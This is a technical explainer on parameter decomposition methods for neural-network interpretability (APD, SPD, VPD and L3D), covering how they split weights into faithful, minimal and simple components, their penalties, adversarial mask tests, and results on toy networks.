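Some of the networks in which APD succeeded were very unlikely to fail in this way. In the five-feature network, each weight belongs to a single feature. Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand to compute four functions, each with its own neurons. These networks are easy to split into parts that sum to their weights, so they are weak evidence about networks whose mechanisms share neurons. Braun and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether the assumption holds beyond toy networks.

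A network may also not have one correct set of mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) compares networks to living things, in which smaller mechanisms are nested inside larger ones and no level is uniquely correct. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells or molecules. Faithfulness is compatible with this view because merging two components leaves the total unchanged, but for the same reason we can't use it to choose a level.

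The sum also treats the weights as one long list, regardless of layer, but APD measures simplicity by rank, which is defined separately for each matrix. A computation spread over several layers may have a higher total rank than essentially the same computation performed in one. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD therefore still slightly privileges layers and may have more trouble finding components that span many of them. They would prefer a measure that depends only on the algorithm, and tentatively suggest adapting the learning coefficient, a quantity from statistical learning theory that reflects how freely a network's weights can vary without changing what the network does.

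## Minimality: deciding which parts an input uses

Faithfulness determines what the components add up to, while minimality requires each input to need as few of them as possible. To train for minimality, a method needs a way to tell which components an input needs. A sparse dictionary's encoder computes a strength for every latent, but a piece of the weights has no such strength.

When only feature 1 is on in the five-feature network, interference gives a reading of 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring arrows. A transcoder's encoder has its own bias and ReLU, so it can set this weak reading to zero, which leaves the latent off. A component of the weights has no threshold, so it passes the 0.31 on, and the network's own bias and ReLU remove it afterwards. We have to look downstream to find out that the component made no difference, so Braun and colleagues use a causal test to filter out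 interference.

The obvious causal test is to remove components and run the network again. With 1,000 components, removing each one individually takes 1,000 extra runs per input, and testing every combination is infeasible. APD, SPD and VPD each replace this test with an estimate that takes less compute.

### Gradient attributions and the top k

APD uses gradients, which give an estimate for every component at once. If the network has d outputs fₒ, and Pᵢⱼ is again component i's contribution to the weight θⱼ, the attribution of component i on an input x is

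Aᵢ(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ ( Σⱼ (∂fₒ/∂θⱼ) Pᵢⱼ )² )

The inner sum estimates how much output o would fall if we removed the component, assuming the output is linear in the weights. We square it before averaging so that a rise in one output doesn't cancel a fall in another.

A training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and compute every component's attribution on every input.
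2. Keep the components with the largest attributions, k per input on average.
3. For each input, add up the components it kept and run the network again with only those weights.
4. Adjust the components to bring the second output closer to the first, while also reducing the faithfulness and simplicity losses.

Because k is an average over the batch, APD can keep several components for one input and none for another. With k = 1.28 and 2,048 inputs, for example, APD keeps the 2,621 largest attributions in the batch.

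Matching the final output may not be enough, since the components could produce it by a different computation from the original network's. So in some experiments, Braun and colleagues also match some hidden activations. They don't want to match all of them, because the theory of computation in superposition predicts that unneeded components add noise to them, which a good decomposition shouldn't have to reproduce. They have no principled rule for choosing which activations to match.

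The straight-line assumption can fail because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a component is usually a large one. For example, the pair of neurons ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) outputs 1 for any s above 1. If a single component supplies all of s = 3, the gradient is zero and so is the component's attribution, but removing it changes the output from 1 to 0. Gradients can also overestimate the effect of removal. If a component adds 2 to a ReLU neuron whose total input is 0.1, the gradient-based estimate is that removing it will lower the neuron's output by 2, but the output can fall only by 0.1.

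In a language model, the first kind of error is likely in attention. Once a head puts nearly all of its attention on one word, small changes barely affect where it attends, so the components that direct its attention there get almost no attribution. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest more elaborate attribution methods. The errors also affect what APD learns, because if it selects the wrong components, step 4 trains those components to reproduce the network's output.

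### Why k is hard to choose

A researcher has to set k before knowing how many mechanisms an input uses. Even when that number is known, there may be no good value of k. Braun and colleagues decomposed a small network that computes 100 functions, each with a 1% chance of being needed on any input. Setting k = 1 matches the average input, which needs one component, but the number of functions needed varies from batch to batch. When a batch needs more functions than the number of components APD may keep, putting two functions into one component lowers the loss. More of the components combined functions in this way when k = 1.

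Braun and colleagues chose k = 1.28 so that this would almost never happen. Most batches were then allowed more components than they needed, and APD used the extra ones by splitting the computation of some functions across several components. When they allowed only one component per input, the decomposition trained at k = 1.28 made large errors on a noticeable share of the functions.

The cut-off also makes training less stable. A component just below the cut-off receives no gradient from the second run, so training can't adjust it based on the effect of leaving it out. A tiny change in its attribution can also switch it on.

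### Learned importance and random masks

SPD drops both the gradients and k. A separate function uses the network's activations to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask drawn uniformly at random from [g, 1]. This is the rule mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ from the faithfulness test, with each rᵢ chosen at random.

If the masked network gives the wrong output, training can raise the importance of the subcomponents whose masking caused the error, or change the subcomponents themselves. One random draw per input and training step was enough, because training has many steps. Masking every matrix at once gives a noisy signal, so SPD also runs the network with only one matrix masked at a time.

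On its own, this would lead to a useless answer. The error is smallest when every importance is 1 and nothing is ever masked. SPD therefore adds a penalty, summed over all the subcomponents:

β Σᵢ gᵢᵖ

Here β sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for lower importances, and p sets the shape of the penalty. The penalty is a smooth stand-in for the number of active components in APD's description length. Together, the two terms lower each importance until masking the subcomponent would reduce accuracy too much.

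*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out that its penalty on importances, unlike the penalties in sparse dictionaries, doesn't need p to be at most 1. With p = 2, a dictionary could lower its penalty from 1 to 0.5 by replacing a latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength 0.5. If a needed subcomponent is split in two, the network still needs both halves in full, so each has an importance of 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 2.

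Unlike APD, SPD gives almost every subcomponent a gradient on every input, because even one with g = 0 is usually partly on. So a subcomponent wrongly assigned an importance of zero can recover. An importance slightly below 1 does little harm, because a g of 0.95 means that we could shrink the subcomponent by up to 5%, but we can still leave it at full strength.

Each subcomponent in SPD has its own tiny importance function, which takes only one number as input, the subcomponent's response vᵀx to the current activation x. In most of the experiments, the function has 16 hidden neurons and 49 parameters in total. This was enough for toy networks, but whether a subcomponent is needed can depend on what happens elsewhere. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives the example of a text that contains the word "bank" twice. Separate functions of this kind have to give both occurrences the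 same importance, although the later one probably matters more for the next word. The paper therefore gives the importance functions information about position.

### Masks chosen to do the most damage

The requirement covers every combination, but random masks test typical ones, and a rare combination can be far worse than the average. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful masks, they found some that made decompositions trained only on random masks do worse than random guessing.

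VPD therefore adds an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts the rᵢ to make the output error as large as possible. It uses gradient ascent, moving each rᵢ in the direction that increases the error and resetting any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Training can counter this by raising a subcomponent's importance, since the adversary can't affect a subcomponent with g = 1, or by changing the subcomponents until the adversary's adjustments no longer cause a large error.

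Starting a new search for every batch would take a lot of compute, so during training the adversary keeps its settings from one batch to the next and improves them by three steps each time. However, training might then produce a decomposition that keeps the adversary stuck on a poor set of masks. To evaluate the result, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search and use the same masks for every text in a batch, so the adversary cannot exploit the noise in any one text.

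VPD also keeps the random masks and gives them equal weight. They mainly stop training from stalling early on, but also from neglecting ordinary combinations in favour of the worst ones. Each random test covers a random subset of the weight matrices, which replaces SPD's separate run for each matrix.

The shape of the penalty also changes during training, as VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4.

| Importance g | Penalty at p = 2 | Penalty at p = 0.4 |
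|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 2, small importances add almost nothing to the penalty, which makes the early stages easier to optimise. At p = 0.4, an importance of 0.1 adds 40% as much to the penalty as an importance of 1, so the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

### Parts that cancel, and parts that back each other up

Suppose an output is the sum of three contributions. Component A adds 1, B subtracts 1 and C adds 2, so the output is 2. Removing A alone gives 1 and removing B alone gives 3, so both should count as needed under the removal test, even though removing them together leaves the output at 2.

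This network is linear, so APD's attributions of 2 for C and 1 each for A and B are exact. Which components APD counts as used still depends on how many it is allowed to keep for the input.

| Components kept | Output | How APD treats A and B |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | Both unneeded |
| C and one of the pair | 3 or 1 | One needed, but the output is wrong |
| All | 2 | Both needed |

The first row passes because APD's second run tries only one combination. If A and B contributed 3 and −3 instead, both would rank above C. If APD could then keep only one component for that input, it would drop C, which produces the answer.

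For SPD, suppose C stays at full strength and A and B have the same importance g. The output is then 2 plus the difference between two random masks. Its average squared error is (1 − g)²/6, and with p = 1 the penalty on the pair is 2βg. Their sum is smallest at g = 1 − 6β, or at g = 0 if β is above 1/6. An adversary would keep A at full strength and shrink B to g, which makes the squared error (1 − g)², six times the average. The next table shows the resulting importance of A and B. The last column weights random and adversarial masks equally, as VPD does, but leaves out VPD's other losses.

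| β | Random masks only | Random and adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.66 |

Both versions mark the pair as needed when the penalty is weak. As the penalty gets stronger, the version with random masks is the first to stop marking it as needed. The difference between the versions grows when more components cancel. With 50 components that each add 1 and 50 that each subtract 1, setting all the importances to zero typically leads to an error of about 3 under random masks and 50 under the worst masks.

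Whether A and B should count as needed also depends on how we group them. If they belong to the same component, a single mask applies to both, so their contributions always cancel and the component is unneeded. VPD masks rank-one subcomponents before grouping them, so its test is stricter than its definition of a component requires. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

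In the reverse case, A and B are backups for each other. Suppose each adds 1 to the s of the neuron pair above, so that s = 2 and the output is 1. Removing either one has no effect on the output, but removing both reduces it to 0. The gradient is zero at s = 2, so APD gives neither any attribution. In SPD and VPD, the output stays correct under every permitted mask only if the two importances add up to at least 1. With p = 2, the penalty is lowest when each has an importance of 0.5. With p = 0.4, it is lowest when one has an importance of 1 and the other 0, and it is the same whichever one has the 1.

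Real networks may contain backups like this. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* notes that some networks repair themselves when a part is missing, so a subcomponent can have high causal importance even though removing it would leave the output intact. A subcomponent's causal importance therefore depends on the chosen set, and can differ between two equally good sets.

### Two meanings of "active"

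Bushnaq and colleagues use the word "active" in two ways. The first is causal importance. The second is the subcomponent activation, which measures how strongly a subcomponent uvᵀ responds to the activation x that reaches its matrix:

a = ‖u‖ vᵀx

The subcomponent activation includes the length of u because the scale of vᵀx alone is arbitrary. Doubling v and halving u doubles vᵀx but leaves the subcomponent unchanged. The subcomponent activation ignores everything that happens after the matrix, whereas causal importance depends on the whole network.

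A piece can respond to an input without being causally important. This happens in the second half of the five-feature network, where the matrix Wᵀ reads the stored features back. Wᵀ is the sum of five rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one arrow. With only feature 1 on, the pieces' responses are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. All five respond, but only the first is causally important, because the bias and the ReLU set the other four outputs to zero however we mask those pieces.

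If features 1 and 3 are both on, the responses are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The network then makes the mistake described earlier and outputs feature 2, which is absent. The piece that reads feature 2 is now the only causally important one in this matrix, because causal importance depends on what produced the network's actual output, whether or not that output was right.

In a wide layer with superposition, each feature that is present causes a weak response in nearly every subcomponent that reads the layer, because even two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04. Most of these responses disappear at a later nonlinearity or are too small to affect the output. A strong response can also disappear if later parts of the network suppress it. On the unmodified network, a subcomponent with no response can't affect the output, because it contributes nothing.

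So the number of active parts depends heavily on the definition. Counting non-zero responses would make nearly any decomposition look dense, and VPD instead tries to make causal importance sparse. The local measure is still useful for studying what a subcomponent reads, since it has a sign and a size.

### What the estimates cost

APD needs a backward pass for each output of the network. That is practical for a toy network, but the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 50,277 outputs at every position, one for each token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues mention random sampling as a possible way to reduce the number of passes to one.

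SPD and VPD avoid that problem but have to train the importance functions. VPD uses a single function for all the subcomponents, a transformer with eight layers of width 2,048. It takes the input activations of all 24 decomposed matrices, 27,648 numbers per position, and predicts 38,912 importances. These dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as in the 67-million-parameter language model being decomposed. The importance function was trained on about a quarter as many tokens as the language model. By a rough count of weights times tokens, training the importance function alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

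β is much easier to set than k, but it still matters. In the network that computes 100 functions, too small a β made many subcomponents important for a single function, and too large a β pushed the importances well below 1 and increased the error. Across its toy networks, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used values from 0.003 down to 0.000005, partly with different values of p. The results for networks of two and three layers also varied with the random starting point.

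At high β, SPD split a single large component into too many pieces. Its masks could go slightly below zero, a side effect of a trick for keeping gradients nonzero, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of the splitting went away once they kept the masks from going negative.

In VPD, the settings that need the most tuning are β, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate. Because of superposition, the unneeded parts all add a little noise, so keeping them slightly reduces the error. β therefore sets how much influence a part must have before it counts as needed. If unneeded parts had no effect and training had no noise or rounding errors, even a vanishingly small β should give the right decomposition the lowest total loss. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests comparing the remaining error with the noise that superposition could plausibly cause, or inserting a known mechanism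 into the network and checking that the method recovers it.

A single cut-off also hides differences in how much influence each subcomponent has. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training a function that predicts, for each subcomponent, how accurate a description can get before it must include that subcomponent. Researchers could then choose between a short, rough description of how the network processes an input and a longer, more exact one.

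### Could the importance function do the work itself?

One objection to an importance function larger than the network is that it might compute the answer itself and then select whichever subcomponents produce it, so that part of the computation happens in the selection. VPD's function wouldn't need to compute the answer, because it takes in activations from every layer of the unmodified network, and the last of these nearly contain it.

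Sparse dictionaries face a similar worry. If finding a feature takes a very complicated encoder, perhaps the network doesn't represent that feature at all. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* mentions this problem and maintains that SPD should in theory work with any method of predicting importances. The paper doesn't explain why, but the reason presumably lies in the masks, which let an importance function guarantee that a subcomponent is present but not that it is absent. One of APD's developers had earlier made the same argument about choosing components.

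An example shows how far this protects the method. Suppose a network outputs 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, and the decomposition has failed to capture the computation that decides between them. But it contains a piece P that always adds 1 and a piece N that always subtracts 1, which faithfulness allows because they sum to zero. A misleading importance function gives P an importance of 1 and N an importance of 0 when the output is 1, and does the reverse when it is −1.

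| How the method sets the masks | Output when the answer is 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Each mask equals the importance | 1 | 0 |
| Random | Between 0 and 1 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 1 |

If the masks were equal to the importances, the trick would work perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on such masks trivially gives almost perfect outputs in practice, so they monitor that score but never optimise it. Random masks only weaken the trick. Leaving both pieces on all the time would give an output of 0 and an error of 1, and the dishonest function still removes two-thirds of that error. Against the adversary it removes none, because the adversary can always switch N back on.

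The reply to the objection therefore depends on how well the adversary finds harmful masks. VPD's decomposition of a language model withstands a short search for them but not a long one, so the importance function could still be hiding some computation. Nobody has measured how much it hides. One check would be to train much smaller importance functions for the same subcomponents. If they did nearly as well, there would be less reason to suspect the large one.

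## Simplicity: keeping each part small

Minimality alone favours treating the whole network as a single component, since every input then needs exactly one component. To rule this out, a method has to favour small components over large ones. APD penalises the rank of each component, SPD fixes it at one, and VPD adds a penalty on how often the network needs each piece.

### Penalising rank

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of orthogonal rank-one pieces. Each singular value is the size of one piece, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A value of 0.001 therefore adds as much to the rank as a value of 10, and shrinking a value during training doesn't lower the rank until the value reaches zero.

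Braun and colleagues replace the rank with a smoother quantity:

L(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) Σₗ Σₘ (λᵢₗₘ)ᵖ

Here sᵢ(x) is 1 if component i is active on input x and 0 otherwise, λᵢₗₘ is the m-th singular value of component i's matrix in layer l, and p is between 0 and 1. The sum over m is the Schatten norm of the matrix, raised to the power p. The table shows why p has to be below 1. Each of the three matrices has singular values that add up to 2.

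| Singular values | Penalty at p = 0.5 | Penalty at p = 1 | Penalty at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 (rank one) | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 1.69 | 2 | 3.62 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The rank-one matrix has the lowest penalty at p = 0.5 and the highest at p = 2. A low power also pushes small singular values strongly toward zero. At p = 0.5, reducing a singular value from 0.01 to zero lowers the penalty as much as reducing another from 1 to 0.81.

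Computing singular values at every training step would be slow, so APD stores each component's matrix as a sum of products uvᵀ and uses the length of u times the length of v in place of each singular value. The penalty then pushes these vectors towards the directions that a singular value decomposition would give.

Unlike the rank, this penalty also falls when a large singular value shrinks. In the toy models of superposition, APD's components were about 10% too short. Other components then have to supply the missing weight, so the simplicity penalty works against faithfulness.

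### Fixing the rank at one

APD components take up so much memory because each one stores a full-sized matrix for every layer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* calls this wasteful if most mechanisms have low rank and occupy few layers. The theory of embedded circuits gives some reason to expect low ranks, since a circuit's rank in each layer is at most the circuit's width.

SPD and VPD therefore start from rank-one subcomponents uvᵀ, each confined to one matrix. The total rank in use equals the number of subcomponents in use, so SPD needs no separate simplicity penalty. This also removes the shrinkage, because the penalty on causal importance doesn't depend on the lengths of u and v.

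A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. Singular value decomposition can't provide this, as the idealised five-feature network shows. Its matrix W has two rows and five columns, and by symmetry its two singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular directions give a valid decomposition. If one of them is the direction of feature 1, the two pieces read the features with these weights:

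| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Piece 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Storing feature 1 takes only the first subcomponent, but storing any other feature takes both. With five subcomponents, one for each column of W, storing each feature takes only one.

Singular value decomposition also depends only on the matrix, not on the inputs or on how later layers use the result. Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD to a singular value decomposition that allows extra pieces and chooses them by their downstream effects. Researchers have found interpretable structure in the singular vectors of trained networks, but Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition can't separate mechanisms in superposition and handles only one layer at a time.

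The exact number of subcomponents matters little as long as it is large enough, because training leaves any extras unused. Bushnaq and colleagues got the best results with up to about twice as many as the network turned out to need. They gave 1,024 subcomponents to some of the 768-by-768 matrices.

A rank-one piece of a single matrix is only one possible building block. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests rank-one pieces that extend across every matrix in the network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* notes that the gradient-based method of searching for directions in weight space allows higher ranks.

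### Several circuits in one rank-one piece

Even a rank-one piece can hold several unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues take their example from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which describes a noise-free design where one circuit runs at a time and a large negative bias switches off the rest. This design can fit 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21.

The circuits form groups of eight that share either the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to. If the eight circuits in a group read from the same place, their matrices have the same v, and

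u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ + … + u₈vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₈)vᵀ

The sum is again a rank-one matrix. When one of the eight circuits runs, this matrix also sends a signal towards the other seven destinations, but the bias blocks it there.

| Decomposition | Parts | Parts needed per input | Rank of each part | Circuits in each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part per circuit | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One part per group | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
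| One part in total | 1 | 1 | up to 8 | 64 |

The limit on rank excludes the last row, but the other two rows have the same importance penalty. APD's description length would even be shorter for the groups, because naming one of 8 parts takes 3 bits, while naming one of 64 takes 6.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some of their own decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to have one role when the activation pointed strongly along v and an unrelated role when it pointed strongly the opposite way. This can happen when a subcomponent computes s = vᵀx and sends s to one ReLU neuron, A, and −s to another, B. Only A fires when s is positive, and only B fires when s is negative. Separate subcomponents for the two neurons would each have one role, and every input would still need only one of them.

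### Penalising frequent use

VPD's answer is to charge more per use for subcomponents that the network needs often. Let nᵢ be the number of positions in a training batch where subcomponent i is causally important, and N the total number of positions. In practice VPD uses the sum of gᵢᵖ as a smooth version of this count. The importance penalty is then proportional to Σᵢ nᵢ, and the new frequency penalty to

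(1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ log₂(1 + nᵢ)

Take a subcomponent that the network needs on 1,000 positions.

| Subcomponents | Σ nᵢ | Σ nᵢ log₂(1 + nᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| One, needed on 1,000 positions | 1,000 | 9,967 |
| Two, each needed on a different 500 | 1,000 | 8,969 |
| Eight, each needed on a different 125 | 1,000 | 6,977 |
| Two, both needed on all 1,000 | 2,000 | 19,934 |

Halving a subcomponent's frequency saves about one unit per use, so the penalty favours splitting the two-role subcomponent and the groups of eight circuits. It doesn't favour cutting a single mechanism into halves that always work together, because both halves would be needed wherever the whole mechanism was. So the penalty is safer than a frequency penalty on the latents of a sparse dictionary, because the dictionary can replace a dense latent with several rarer ones without having to match the network's weights.

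VPD gives the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance penalty. With these weights, splitting the subcomponent in two reduces the total penalty by about 8% if the two roles never coincide. If the network uses both roles at more than about 8% of the 1,000 positions, splitting no longer reduces the penalty. The frequency term is also about five times as large as the importance term here, so increasing its weight makes the whole decomposition sparser. Bushnaq and colleagues found that setting this weight too low tended to produce fewer subcomponents, each with too many unrelated roles.

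Their theoretical argument for the logarithm is about precision. Suppose we store a subcomponent's numbers with b bits each, which leaves a rounding error proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. Assume that this error affects the output only on the n positions that need the subcomponent, and that on each of them it changes the output by an amount proportional to the error raised to some power q. The total damage is then proportional to

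n × 2^(−qb)

To keep it below a fixed limit, b must be at least (1/q) log₂ n plus a constant. If q = 2, for example, a subcomponent that the network needs four times as often takes one more bit per number. Describing each input separately requires restating the subcomponent at all n positions, so the total length includes a term proportional to n log₂ n.

The argument assumes that errors in all subcomponents do similar damage on all inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this penalty largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best one.

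The penalty also doesn't distinguish two unrelated roles from two halves of one function. If the next layer adds the outputs of neurons A and B, the result is ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), which is the absolute value of s. Most people would call that one computation, but the penalty still favours splitting it.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may have a higher rank or run through several matrices, in which case no single subcomponent can contain all of it. In the toy networks of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the researchers could tell which subcomponents belonged together because they knew the mechanisms in advance. For other networks, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by description length, using the same formula as APD:

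1. Put each subcomponent in its own group. A group counts as needed on a position if any of its members has an importance above 0.01.
2. For every pair of groups, calculate how much merging them would change the description length.
3. Merge one pair, chosen at random but with a strong preference for the pairs that score best. The best pair has an 18% chance, and the top five together have 63%. The randomness helps the search avoid getting stuck on a poor grouping.
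4. Repeat until only one group is left, then return to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

As in APD, α sets how often two subcomponents must occur together before they merge, so the researcher can choose that frequency first and work out α from it.

The procedure compares importances only at the same position in a text, which is a problem for attention. A head compares a query computed at one word with keys computed at earlier words, so a query subcomponent and the key subcomponent it works with may never be important at the same position. The two halves of an absolute value also stay separate, because they are never both important at the same position.

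Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analysis and didn't tune α carefully, because individual subcomponents were usually interpretable without the groups. But a subcomponent with a clear role may still be only one part of a larger mechanism, so their results provide little evidence about how large the network's mechanisms are.

### What rank leaves out

A rank-one piece can feed one neuron or thousands, so rank is a poor measure of how complicated a component's computation is. The frequency penalty helps when those neurons are used on different inputs, but not when they all compute the same complicated function together.

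Rank and APD's penalty also depend on how the network divides a computation into layers. At p = 0.5, a component with a singular value of 2 in one layer has a penalty of 1.41, while one with a singular value of 1 in each of two layers has a penalty of 2. This may have affected APD's decomposition of the network that Braun and colleagues built by hand to compute four functions. APD put some of one function's output weights in another function's component. Braun and colleagues suspect that either the penalty was too large for weights that are alone in their layer or hand-built networks are difficult to decompose.

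The learning coefficient, their tentative alternative to rank, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which different weights can give the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) measures complexity by how much room there is around a trained network's weights. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most c above the minimum. As c shrinks, V(c) shrinks roughly in proportion to

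c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A larger λ means that the volume shrinks faster, so the weights have to be more exact. Two tiny linear networks that both compute y = x show the difference from rank.

| Network | Weights | Total rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = wx, with w = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| y = abx, with a = b = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

In the second network, a can grow if b shrinks to match, so the extra weight does not increase the precision the network needs. The total rank doubles, but λ stays the same. *The Local Learning Coefficient* gives this as a property of a good complexity measure, since two models that are essentially the same should be equally complex.

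Applying this to parameter components isn't straightforward. Braun and colleagues have in mind a version that varies only some of the weights. A parameter component is a single direction in weight space, and if the loss rises with the square of the distance along that direction, λ is 1/2 however complicated the component is. Researchers would therefore have to decide which other weights may vary along with it. The coefficient also describes small changes to the weights, whereas SPD requires that unneeded parts can shrink all the way to zero.

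The computation needed to estimate λ is another obstacle. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the usual estimators need many passes through the data. The paper proposes a related volume measure that needs only a few samples. This measure can also use the KL divergence between the outputs of the altered and original networks instead of the training loss. VPD already uses this divergence to compare a masked network with the original.

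## Evidence from small trained networks

Small networks are useful tests for parameter decomposition because researchers can often work out in advance which mechanisms a correct method should find. They also make it easiest to check whether training produces anything like the hand-designed circuits in superposition. APD and SPD have recovered the expected mechanisms in most of these tests. But the network meant to be the hardest test, which had more functions to compute than neurons, probably wasn't computing in superposition.

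### Recovering the columns of a matrix

The simplest test is the toy model of superposition from the pentagon example. Its expected mechanisms are rank-one matrices, each keeping one column of W. Braun and colleagues ran APD on the version with five features in two dimensions and on a larger one with 40 features in ten dimensions. For each column of W, they found the component closest to it in direction, then measured the cosine similarity between the two and compared their lengths. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports the same measurements for SPD.

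| Network | APD: cosine | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD gets the directions almost exactly right but makes the components 7–11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference contributes to the shortfall. Interference adds noise to the original network's output, and components trained to match that output also match the noise, so each one includes small amounts of the other mechanisms. APD was also brittle on the five-feature network. To get these results, Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions on the sum of the components instead of on the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere.

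SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result from different random starting points. It had 20 subcomponents for the five columns, and the extra 15 shrank to almost nothing.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also includes a harder version, with an identity matrix between the two halves of the network:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The extra layer copies the hidden activation unchanged. This is close to the rotation test Sharkey wanted to see, and APD failed on it. SPD again found the columns of W. For the identity matrix, it used only two subcomponents in the two-dimensional network and ten in the ten-dimensional one. These subcomponents sum to the identity, and the network needs nearly all of them on every input. So SPD didn't split the copying layer into ever more specific pieces, even though it had spare subcomponents. This supports the argument that requiring the parts to sum to the weights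 prevents feature splitting, at least for a layer this simple.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

In these networks, each column of W belongs to a single feature, so mechanisms hardly overlap. Braun and colleagues therefore designed a network whose functions have to share neurons. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and for each input xᵢ it must output

xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

A fixed random matrix writes the inputs xᵢ into a residual stream of width 1,000, and its transpose reads the outputs back. The residual stream carries the xᵢ past the MLP, so the MLP only has to add the 100 ReLUs, but it has just 50 neurons. One neuron can compute one ReLU perfectly, so the MLP could compute 50 of the functions and leave out the rest. The trained network seemed to treat all 100 functions alike, and its error was lower than that solution would give.

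Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each one used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that function. To test whether the components were separate, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. Some components also contained part of a second function, so removing them caused errors whenever an input used that function.

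When the 50 neurons were divided between two successive MLPs, APD still found components for single functions, spread over both layers, but more components than before covered two functions.

Like APD, SPD found one subcomponent per function in the MLP's first matrix, but without the traces of second functions that appeared in APD's result. APD had divided the second matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, but SPD found 50 rank-one pieces in it. Nearly all of them are needed for every function, so they amount to one component of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a poor choice of k.

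SPD's version may well be right, but before running it the researchers thought either answer was possible. So for the second matrix, the experiment compared two methods without a known answer to check them against.

SPD also decomposed a version with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers, which APD struggled with. It found one component per function across the three input matrices and a single component of rank 51 across the three output matrices.

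### Circuits that share weights

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), the method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, looks for circuits in a network's gradients. For each input, it picks a second input at random and computes the gradient g of the difference between the two outputs. It then rebuilds each gradient from a few learned directions in weight space:

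g ≈ V_out top(V_in g)

V_in computes a coefficient for each direction, "top" keeps the largest 10% of the coefficients in a batch and sets the others to zero, and V_out adds up the corresponding directions. A circuit counts as active on an input if L3D keeps its coefficient, which means that a small change to the weights along that direction would noticeably affect the output. SPD instead tests whether removing the piece completely would change the output.

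On the five-feature network, L3D found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. The paper attributes the error to interference between features that are present together.

The next test used a network whose circuits share weights. The network passes ten inputs through five hidden units, and each output is a different weighted sum of all ten inputs. Each expected circuit carries one input's contribution to every output, so all the circuits use the same output weights. L3D found ten directions that each match one input, with an error of 6.4%. The contributions calculated from these directions agreed well with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

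Two harder tests were less conclusive:

- **Circuits of higher rank.** Thirty inputs came in six groups of five that were always positive or negative together, so each expected circuit had rank five. L3D found a direction for each group, but rank-one directions described the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so the test reveals little about whether L3D can identify a circuit's rank.
- **Squares.** A network with four hidden layers squared each of five inputs. L3D found a direction for each function, but with an error of 32%. The limit on coefficients probably explains much of this, because it allowed only half a direction per input on average.

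The researchers also shifted the weights of the squaring network along one direction at a time. Each shift mainly changed the matching output, even when the shift was fairly large, so in this network the gradients were a reasonable guide to the effects of larger changes. L3D's error was higher, at 40%, on one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. Many of the 100 directions still had a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank".

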